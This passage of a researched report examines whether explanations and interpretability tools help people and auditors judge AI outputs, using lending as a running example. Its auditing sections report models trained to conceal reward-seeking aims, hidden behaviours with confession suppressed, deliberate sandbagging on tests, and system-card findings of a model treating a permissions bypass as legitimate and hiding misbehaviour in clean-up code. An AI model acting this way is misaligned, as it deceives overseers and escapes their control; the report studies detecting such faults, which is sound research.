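Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of text that language models show their users. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. DeepSeek-R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

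Palod and colleagues divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a separately written argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
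| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative". Their figures do not support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw the answer alone, and about the same share of wrong ones. (The paper's precision and recall figures imply slightly different rates for wrong answers, about 53% with the answer alone and 55% with a trace, but the difference is tiny either way.)

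They also write that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased "false trust" compared with showing the answer alone. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But by that definition, false trust was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, versus 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided arguments. None of their significance tests compares either group with the answer-only group, because every test compares a group with the people who saw both sides.

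The results for two-sided arguments are more encouraging, but the groups were small, each making only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. The 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong answers accepted was 37% to 57% with two-sided arguments and 44% to 64% with the answer alone, and a direct test found no significant difference. Compared with people who saw both sides, people who saw one-sided arguments accepted significantly more wrong answers (p = 0.017), and people who saw the answer alone made significantly fewer correct judgments overall (p = 0.032). But Palod and colleagues ran 15 such tests, so a result as strong as either of these could easily turn up by chance, and a much larger trial is needed to establish whether two-sided arguments help.

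Two-sided arguments may work partly by making people doubt every answer. Palod and colleagues told the model to write reasons against all its answers, even the right ones. For one right answer, it listed mistakes that somebody might make in the calculation, such as forgetting a factor of one half, but found no actual mistake. Compared with one-sided arguments, two-sided ones reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 percentage points and of right answers by 6.3. If those reductions were the same for other models, people would make more correct judgments with one-sided arguments whenever the model was right more than 64% of the time.

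That sum gives both kinds of error equal weight, but a lender would consider one worse than the other. Suppose the officers review only recommendations to approve a loan. Accepting a wrong one costs £5,000, and rejecting a right one loses £500 in profit. Two-sided arguments would then be the better choice unless the model was right more than about 95% of the time.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the traces. However, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 reached its answers. The traces may not be faithful either, but they did come from R1. People's sense of having understood a model is therefore poor evidence that they have understood it.

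When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Muddled traces seem to have worked as a warning, since most of the answers that came with them were wrong. A firm that tidied up its model's traces to make them more convincing could remove that warning.

### Car prices, shop stock and circuit boards

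Some experiments have used tasks closer to a company's daily work. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made a first guess, saw an AI's recommendation and then gave a final answer. About half of them also saw SHAP values showing how each feature of the car had affected the recommendation. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs until its recommendations were wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback on their performance.

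On average, participants switched from a wrong guess to a right answer 0.6 times and from a right guess to a wrong answer once. The correlations in the paper imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more switches to a wrong answer, and about 0.1 more to a right answer, than people without them. With 200 participants, differences that small could be due to chance.

Matschak and colleagues put more weight on what participants said in a questionnaire afterwards. People who found the AI transparent had followed both its good and its bad advice more often, to almost exactly the same extent. The researchers propose that transparency helps people catch errors but also makes them think the AI is more competent and more responsible for the outcome, which leads them to follow bad advice. This is plausible, and it would explain why so many experiments find an average effect near zero. But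 the researchers randomised only the explanations, not how transparent, competent or responsible people thought the AI was. Someone who had followed the AI 10 times out of 12 might well decide afterwards that it was clear and competent.

People can also reject good advice because they understand it. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop. Some of the recommendations they received came from an algorithm whose rule they could follow, and others from an opaque algorithm that performed about equally well. When employees were very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the opaque algorithm and got better results with it.

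Interviews suggested two reasons. Employees who could follow the simple rule thought they saw what it had missed and overruled it, often wrongly. Employees accepted the opaque algorithm partly because colleagues they respected had helped develop and test it. By the standard of justified trust, the colleagues' approval was a good reason to rely on the algorithm only if they would have objected to a bad one.

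This is a disadvantage of interpretable models, but only for firms that let their staff overrule them. A lender could use an interpretable scorecard, let its validators study every line and show loan officers only the score. The validators could still find faults, which is the advantage Rudin claims for interpretable models, and loan officers would not be encouraged to adjust the rule case by case.

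*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success. Workers at an electronics factory inspected images of products for defects with an AI's help. Some saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw a heat map highlighting the parts of the image that had most affected the verdict. Across 9,600 inspections, the heat maps raised performance by 7.7 percentage points. In a second experiment, radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays, and heat maps raised their performance by 4.7 points across 5,650 assessments.

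### Whether the user can check the answer

The heat maps and the SHAP values in the car experiment both explain a model's output by dividing it among parts of the input, but a heat map also shows the user where to check. A factory worker who sees a bright patch can look at that part of the circuit board and see whether it has a defect, while a person who learns that a car's mileage lowered its estimated price still doesn't know what the car is worth.

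Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld made this the basis of a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that for most tasks, most explanations don't allow this. For example, working out by hand whether 8,633 is prime takes a long time. But if a model answers that it is not prime and adds that 89 × 97 = 8,633, anyone can check the answer in a minute and would notice if the explanation were false.

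The theory fits most of these results. Links to sources helped because people could look up the fact, and contradictory population figures helped because people could divide one by the other. The employees who stocked the shops could follow the simple algorithm's rule but couldn't check how many coats a shop would sell next month, so understanding the rule made them more confident without giving them more information. The results for reasoning traces fit less well. Among people who said they could not solve a problem at all, those who saw a trace judged 58.9% of answers correctly, compared with 46.7% for those who saw only the answer, although these subgroups were even smaller. Those who saw a trace may have been able to spot a confused argument even though they couldn't solve the problem themselves.

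No explanation lets a loan officer check, when she decides on a loan, whether the applicant will repay it. She can check facts, such as whether the model misread the applicant's payslip. She can also notice when the model doesn't account for something she knows, such as an offer of a job that starts next week. Suppose 30 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations come from misread documents and 70 from misjudged risk. An explanation that displays the inputs could expose at most the 30, and would give the officer little help in spotting the other 70.

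An explanation can work in this way without revealing much about the model. The heat map helps the factory worker because it shows her where to look, and it would help just as much if an experienced colleague had drawn it. Kim and colleagues' sources came from a search product and had no connection with how Theta reached its answers, since Theta did not exist. The best results in these experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for giving people something to check than for the idea that understanding a model helps them decide when to rely on it.

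Changing the decision procedure may help more than changing the explanation. In the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the measures that improved appropriate reliance included making people think before they saw the advice and offering them a second opinion. Explanations based on input features or similar examples had no effect. A lender could require officers to record their own decision before they see the model's recommendation, which takes a few minutes per file and requires no knowledge of the model. These records would also let the lender count how often officers take good advice and resist bad advice.

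### From loan officers to model validators

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who know little about the task and have a few minutes for each case. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often people paid to take online surveys. Haag notes that most of the research uses after-the-fact explanations, so there were too few experiments with interpretable models to compare the two. The factory workers and radiologists did better with explanations, but it is unclear from these experiments whether this was because they were experts or because their task was visual and suited to heat maps.

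The experiments also made the AI wrong far more often than most firms would tolerate. Kim and colleagues, Palod and colleagues, and Matschak and colleagues all set the error rate at 50%, a sensible way to collect enough errors to study. But a loan officer whose model is right 97 times in 100 may go weeks without seeing a serious mistake. She could easily become less watchful than participants who saw errors in half their cases, so people may accept a larger share of wrong recommendations in practice than in the laboratory.

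A bank's model validators have weeks to study a model, may be able to read its weights, and decide once whether the bank should use it at all. An experiment in which members of the public accept or reject single answers cannot show whether these specialists learn anything useful from a model's internals. Persuasion could still be a problem. Validators write reports for a committee that has not seen the model, and a fluent report in favour of approval may affect the committee as a one-sided argument affected Palod and colleagues' participants. A bank could ask the validators to include the best case against the model, though none of these studies tested that.

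In a suitable experiment, researchers would plant faults in some models and count how many sound and faulty models validators cleared with and without access to the internals. If validators cleared 90% of sound models and 30% of faulty ones, as team A did, ten models of each kind would probably be enough to show that they cleared sound models more often than faulty ones. If they cleared 90% of sound models and 80% of faulty ones, it would take about 200 of each. No bank could afford to have its validators spend weeks on each of 400 models, so a bank might never find out whether a slightly useful inspection was better than none.

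## Experiments on models: whether looking inside finds and fixes faults

Since 2025, researchers have trained hundreds of language models to misbehave in known ways, then measured how often an investigator identifies the fault with and without access to the model's internals. AI agents can inspect models on this scale, which a bank's staff could not. Other researchers have used internals to flag or correct individual wrong answers. Internal access helped in some of these experiments, but methods that don't use internals often did as well or better.

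### How the methods work

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which changes it. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses lists of 3,584 numbers. Single activations are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Researchers therefore look for features, which are recognisable properties that the network encodes as particular combinations of many activations, called directions.

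A probe looks for one such direction. A researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as "hazard" and "harmless", records the activations **h** for each, and fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{hazard})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

is close to 1 for hazards and close to 0 for the rest. With only two activations, **h** = (2, −1), weights **w** = (1.5, 0.5) and *b* = −1, the exponent's sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information. The model may still make no use of it.

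A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It's a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of features **f** and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

$$\mathbf{f}=\max(0,\;W_1\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_1),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}=W_2\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_2.$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on active features, ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λΣ*f<sub>i</sub>*, so only a few features should be active at once. Someone then reads the texts that activate a feature and guesses a label for it, such as "missed payments". Barez and colleagues also list defects in the features: some never activate, some duplicate others, and a second training run may produce a different set.

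Researchers use circuit tracing to study how features work together. They replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, run one prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. They then discard the weak links and check the rest by altering features in the original model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to the answer Austin. When the researchers swapped in features for California, the model answered Sacramento. The method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

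Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding a direction **d** at some strength *α*:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\alpha\,\mathbf{d}.$$

A common choice for **d** is the model's average activations on cases it got right minus its average activations on cases it got wrong. If changing the activations along **d** changes the output as predicted, then that direction affects what the model does, which a probe alone can't establish.

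### Searching for planted faults

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, an auditing game. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it expected its automated graders to reward, even when users would not want it, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then looked for the problem. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

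Four teams are too few to prove much. Even if access made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that the only losing team was the one without access. The winners also had the training data, so they could find the hidden aim by searching documents, without looking at the model's activations.

Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many runs. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to success. But Anthropic had also used this task to develop the agent, so the rates may not carry over to other models.

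In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using chat alone and 58.0% with its best tool, which did not look inside the model. With that tool, a second model wrote a variety of opening texts, and the target continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot.

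The internal tools helped the agent with only the easiest of the four groups of models. In that group, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time with chat alone, an average of 46.9% with the internal tools, and 86.6% with the best outside tool. If the lender's 400 faulty models that passed its tests were like this group, the agent would identify about 161 with chat alone, 188 with a typical internal tool and 346 with the best outside tool. In the two groups trained more strongly against confessing, the internal tools slightly lowered the agent's success rate on average.

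That outside tool may owe some of its success to how the researchers planted the faults. The models whose faults were easiest to find had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so getting them to write more documents was a good way to expose it. A firm that rents a model may also be unable to use the tool, because some vendors allow only chat access.

The agent didn't always use the evidence it had. One group of models criticised AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent spotted this in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation. The autoencoder also produced relevant features for models that cheated on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they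 didn't have, which misled the agent.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark measures how often an investigator identifies a fault but not how often it would report a fault in a sound model. The lender needs both figures, because an investigator that reported a fault in every model would catch every fault and still be as useless as team B.

### A hidden rule with ten fields

Most of these planted behaviours are unlike anything in a credit model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) came closer by training 720 small language models to follow hidden decision trees. Each model received ten fields, such as a car's year, colour and horsepower, and answered yes or no using a rule based on one to four of them. An AI investigator saw the model's answers to ten random cases, sometimes with the output of one tool for inspecting the model's internals, and then predicted the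 model's answers to other cases. The table shows the percentage of answers the investigator predicted correctly for models not trained to explain themselves.

| Evidence besides the ten answers | 1 field | 2 fields | 3 fields | 4 fields | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 83.9 | 64.5 | 57.2 | 75.0 |
| Model's own stated reason | 97.0 | 87.1 | 64.2 | 57.3 | 76.4 |
| Best gradient method | 96.6 | 90.4 | 70.9 | 60.8 | 79.7 |
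| Sparse autoencoder | 94.1 | 81.3 | 65.9 | 58.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 92.3 | 79.2 | 65.0 | 57.2 | 73.3 |

Gradients were the only kind of internal evidence that consistently helped. A gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing a field changed slightly. Gradients helped even more with identifying which fields mattered, raising the overlap between the fields the investigator named and those in the rule from 61.6% to 78.4%. The other tools' results mostly depended on which field they were reading, whether or not the rule used it.

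When Zhong and colleagues instead trained models to explain their rules truthfully, asking for a reason gave 81.8% accuracy, better than any internal tool. When they trained models to give false reasons, asking gave 73.1%, slightly worse than using the ten answers alone. An inspector would most want another source of evidence when a model gives false reasons, and the best gradient method still reached 78.7% in that case.

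They also proved a limit on how much any internal tool can help. Let *Y* be the model's answer to a new case *X*, *D* the answers already seen, *V* the model's own explanation and *W* the tool's output. For an ideal investigator,

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

where *I* measures how much the tool reveals about the answer that the other evidence does not. If that is zero, so is the gain, however detailed and accurate the tool's output may be. Team B is the same result in miniature.

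This experiment's weakness for a lender is that it allowed the investigator at most ten cases. The best gradient method led by about ten points when the investigator saw only three cases, and its lead shrank as the investigator saw more. A lender can test its own scoring model as often as it likes, changing one field at a time, which reveals much the same thing as a gradient. This is much harder with a model that reads letters.

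### Whether planted faults are a fair test

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted faults more like the discrimination a lender might worry about. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to let a patient's sex, age or race influence their medical answers, for example by choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI investigator examined 163 models. It saw ten biased answers and could then question the model and use internal tools. All three internal tools helped it identify the racial bias, but one of them, steering, made it worse at identifying the age bias.

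Investigators without internal access did best when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias. Internal evidence could therefore have helped most when the reasoning did not mention it, but the tools did not reliably provide that help.

Planting a fault can damage the rest of the model, which may explain some of the poor results for internal tools. Wang and colleagues examined some of the *Pando* models and found that training had made them worse at general conversation. When they retrained the models more gently, one internal method, which translates activations into likely next words, tended to improve most where the models' general abilities had recovered most.

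Planted faults can also make internal tools look more effective than they are. A model trained to keep a word secret may have that word active in its internals when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an inspector only has to look for a word that seems out of place. But the cause of an ordinary mistake is often in the prompt, where anyone can read it without internal tools.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes that nobody had planted. They collected odd behaviour from models' answers to real users' prompts, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts because the names of two quantities, "max" and "min", misled it. When the agent changed the names to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts. Investigations like this used only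 behavioural testing and cost about $1 to $2 each.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked a separate AI to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for any of the three families of AI tested as predictors. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this did not improve the predictions either.

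The tools' output usually covered both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. The predictors needed that link, since they could already read about the prompt and the behaviour in the conversation.

This test ruled out steering the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. It also covered only behaviour that somebody could explain by editing a prompt, which doesn't require internal tools. Those tools might still be useful for behaviour that no prompt edit can explain, but their failure in this test gives little reason to rely on them when nobody can check the results.

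In another auditing game, investigators looked for models that deliberately did badly on tests. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that probes and sparse autoencoders showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were faulty. It treats this as weak evidence that the tools would have worked in a blind search. A bank should be equally cautious when a vendor demonstrates an inspection method on a known fault.

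### What developers have learned from internals

Anthropic uses evidence from inside its models in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. One of its tools, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two copies of a language model. The first describes an activation in words, and the second uses the description to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, in the hope that a reader can also learn from them what the activation represents.

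The clearest practical success came before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the autoencoders' explanations suggested the model kept treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

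The fault was obvious without internal access, because English speakers would notice a reply in Russian. Looking at the internals helped to find the cause, but the advantage is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues found that Claude Opus could guess this cause, and the causes of three other published examples, from a description of the behaviour alone. Both the guess and the tool's output were only leads until someone checked the training data.

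A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested is different, because reading its answers may not reveal it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check their tool's readings against what the model actually believed, so they checked whether the readings varied as they should. The tool reported suspicion more often in tests than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Justified trust requires this kind of check, which makes this one of the better uses of internal evidence. Developers can learn from the readings that their tests look artificial, which they could not learn from test scores alone.

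The same tool also produces false details. Given a passage about a royal dynasty, it may name a king the passage never mentions. Its descriptions tend to be right about the theme but wrong about the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have more confidence in a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words. A validator could use these descriptions to decide what to test next, but shouldn't quote a single one as a finding.

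Recent system cards contain stronger conclusions, for example that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, or that it knew its clean-up code concealed misbehaviour. In an article about their experiment, Karvonen and colleagues point out that the first claim is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions if it had thought the bypass was wrong. The tools provide only suggestive evidence that a belief like this caused the model's behaviour. Most system cards also don't report what a careful reader would have concluded from the conversation alone, so a customer can't tell how much was learned by examining the internals.

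### Flagging individual wrong answers

A lender that can't certify a whole model may still want a warning when one of its answers is probably wrong. An outside method is to ask the same question several times. If the model invents an answer, it may invent a different one each time. Researchers group the answers by meaning and calculate

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of answers in group *i*. If a model reads an applicant's salary as £45,000 ten times out of ten, *H* is 0. If it gives three different salaries five, three and two times, *H* is about 1.03. This method, called semantic entropy, works on a rented model, but it multiplies the running cost and misses any error that the model repeats consistently.

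A probe can flag likely wrong answers in a single run. Researchers usually compare such alarms by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect alarm gives 1. Suppose three wrong answers get alarm scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and four right ones get 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.92.

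You can't tell from AUROC how many errors the alarm will catch, because that depends on the threshold its owner sets. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm in this example catches two of the three wrong answers and flags no right ones. At 0.35, it catches all three but also flags one right answer.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), Obeso, Arditi and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Another model provided the labels by checking each item against web searches. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. This is the best evidence here that using a model's internals can beat a reasonable outside method. However, the probe learned from labelled examples, which semantic entropy doesn't need.

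Sparse autoencoders have a weaker record at detecting faults. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with ordinary probes and other simple methods across 113 datasets. The autoencoder classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to the other methods did not consistently improve results. A firm that wants to detect one known kind of error should probably start with a simple probe.

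### A probe for medical emergencies

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested detection and correction on the same task. They collected 400 short clinical cases, and doctors judged that 144 of them contained a hazard that needed action, such as a dangerous drug interaction. When asked to sort the cases, Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144, or 45%. A probe trained on the model's activations distinguished hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

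Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the information inside the model and its output. They subtract the model's sensitivity of 45.1%, the share of hazards it caught at one particular threshold, from the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. These are different measures, so the subtraction doesn't make sense. Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified about 96% of cases correctly and the model 70%, a gap of about 26 points.

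Even that gap partly depends on how the researchers read the model's answers. They searched the answers for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%.

The probe also had an advantage over the model because it learned from cases that doctors had already labelled. Its success shows that someone with labels can extract the answer from the activations, but not that the model had worked out the answer and ignored it. The probe scored 0.96 even at the first of the 28 layers, where the model has done little processing, so much of the signal may be in the choice of words.

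Some of it may not even concern medicine. One doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that recognised only whether the doctor had invented the case would achieve an AUROC of

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{132}{144}+\tfrac{188}{256}\right)\approx 0.83.$$

The probe did better than that, so it probably detected more than the source. But the real messages contained only 12 hazards, which is too few to show how well the probe would work on real patients.

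Such a probe could still be useful for flagging doubtful cases for human review, as Basu and colleagues suggest. Suppose a lender's probe flagged 90% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. If 2,000 of the lender's 100,000 decisions were wrong, underwriters would review 6,700 files and find 1,800 errors. At 15 minutes a file, that would take 1,675 hours, which may well be worth paying for. If only ten decisions were wrong, underwriters would spend about 1,250 hours to find nine errors.

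To train the probe, the lender would need examples of the errors it wanted to catch. It could collect examples of misread payslips, but not of a fault it didn't suspect, so this kind of probe would not have helped the lender in the town divided by a river.

### Correcting the model

Basu and colleagues then tried to make the model act on the information in its activations. They used four approaches, including one on Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computations through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can adjust. The table shows how many missed hazards each change corrected and how many correct detections it turned into misses. "Random" means the researchers changed randomly chosen concepts or directions.

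| Model and change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: patch activations at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
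| Qwen: steer in a random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Strong steering had the best result, a net gain of 15 hazards caught, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. The true benefit may be smaller, because the researchers calculated the steering direction from the same hazards they tested it on and ran out of computing time to test a random direction at strength 10. At strength 5, a random direction corrected three misses and caused nine new ones, so the chosen direction probably did matter. The comparison also covers only hazards, so steering might have caught more of them by making the model more likely to flag any message, which would also raise more false alarms about harmless ones.

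The sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect. The experiment doesn't show whether later layers undid the change, as Basu and colleagues suggest, or the features were poor. The researchers trained the autoencoder on only 62,662 sets of activations, whereas developers of such tools often use billions. On average, 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active at once, which is not very sparse.

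Changing Steerling's hazard-related concepts worked no better than changing random ones. More than 99.9% of the concept values were close to zero, and the model seems to have carried most of the relevant information outside the concepts. A user could therefore read every concept and still not see what determined the answer, which matters to anyone buying a model advertised as interpretable.

These models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, and did a single task, so the exact rates are no guide to a current product. But other research also gives firms little reason to try steering first. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of controlling what two open models wrote, and found that ordinary written instructions worked better than steering with sparse autoencoders or any other internal method it tried. A firm can also retrain the model, or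 send the cases it handles badly to staff. Each remedy needs fresh testing, because a correction can break something else.

### Proofs about a model

Understanding can do something that no number of sample tests can, which is to prove that a model will behave in a certain way on every input of a given kind. Consider a scorecard with ten fields and five bands in each. The lender wants to be sure that moving an applicant into a higher income band never lowers her score. If it could only run the scorecard, it would have to compare neighbouring income bands for every combination of the other nine fields:

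$$4\times5^9=7{,}812{,}500\ \text{comparisons}.$$

If it knows that the scorecard adds up separate points for each field, it can ignore the other nine fields, because their points cancel out. It then needs only four comparisons, one for each step from an income band to the next. These prove the point for all 9.8 million kinds of applicant, whereas the same four tests on a black box would prove it for only one.

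Gross, Agrawal and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running such a network on every possible input would prove how accurate it is, but four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64<sup>4</sup>, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Someone who has worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it can instead check those two steps separately and combine the worst cases, which takes much less computation.

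They wrote 102 such proof strategies and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network. These proofs usually guaranteed a lower accuracy, because each simplification left out small irregularities in the network and the proof had to assume that these all did as much harm as possible. A more faithful account of the network gave a better guarantee, which makes this an unusually strict test of whether an explanation leaves out something important.

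Researchers have since extended the method to small networks that do modular addition and similar arithmetic. These networks have thousands of parameters or somewhat more, while a commercial language model has billions, and the irregularities that weaken the proofs accumulate as networks grow. A proof also needs an exact definition of the right answer, such as "the largest of four numbers" or "a higher income never lowers the score". "A sound lending decision" has no exact definition, so even a lender that could prove things about a large model would have to prove narrower properties.

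## Deployed systems: faults that inspection found and failures that it would not have prevented

In the experiments, researchers knew which models were faulty because they had planted the faults themselves. Firms and hospitals don't have that advantage, but some faults in real models have been described in enough detail to ask what went wrong, whether someone who knew the model's internals would have seen the fault, and whether better testing would have revealed it.

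### The asthma rule

The best-known fault that inspection caught was in a medical model. In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount the episode in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUROC of 0.86 (0.5 is no better than guessing), while logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, reached 0.77.

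A third method produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. In the records, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it for asthma, but rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk if pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but had a visible weight for asthma that they could change.

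Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model with some pairs of inputs to data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients and 46 fields. It reached an AUROC of 0.857 on patients left out of the fitting, slightly better than the two opaque methods they compared it with. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with two patterns that the original project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason.

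A larger accuracy test would not have exposed any of this. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the model's low risk scores for them were accurate. But a tester could have changed only the asthma field in one patient's record and run the model again, just as one could have changed the postcode in the divided town. With 46 fields, trying each in turn is quick. The case is strong evidence against relying on accuracy alone, but weaker evidence that a firm needs a readable model. The readable model did show the effect of every field, including those nobody had thought to check.

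Lenders can make the same mistake. Suppose a lender's staff phoned its 1,000 self-employed borrowers every month to sort out late payments. Only 4% of them defaulted, compared with 5% of other borrowers, but 12% would have defaulted without the calls. A model fitted to these records will predict a lower risk of default for self-employed borrowers, and tests on other borrowers from the same period will show the same pattern. If the lender then stops the calls because the model rates these borrowers as safe, their defaults will rise from 40 to 120.

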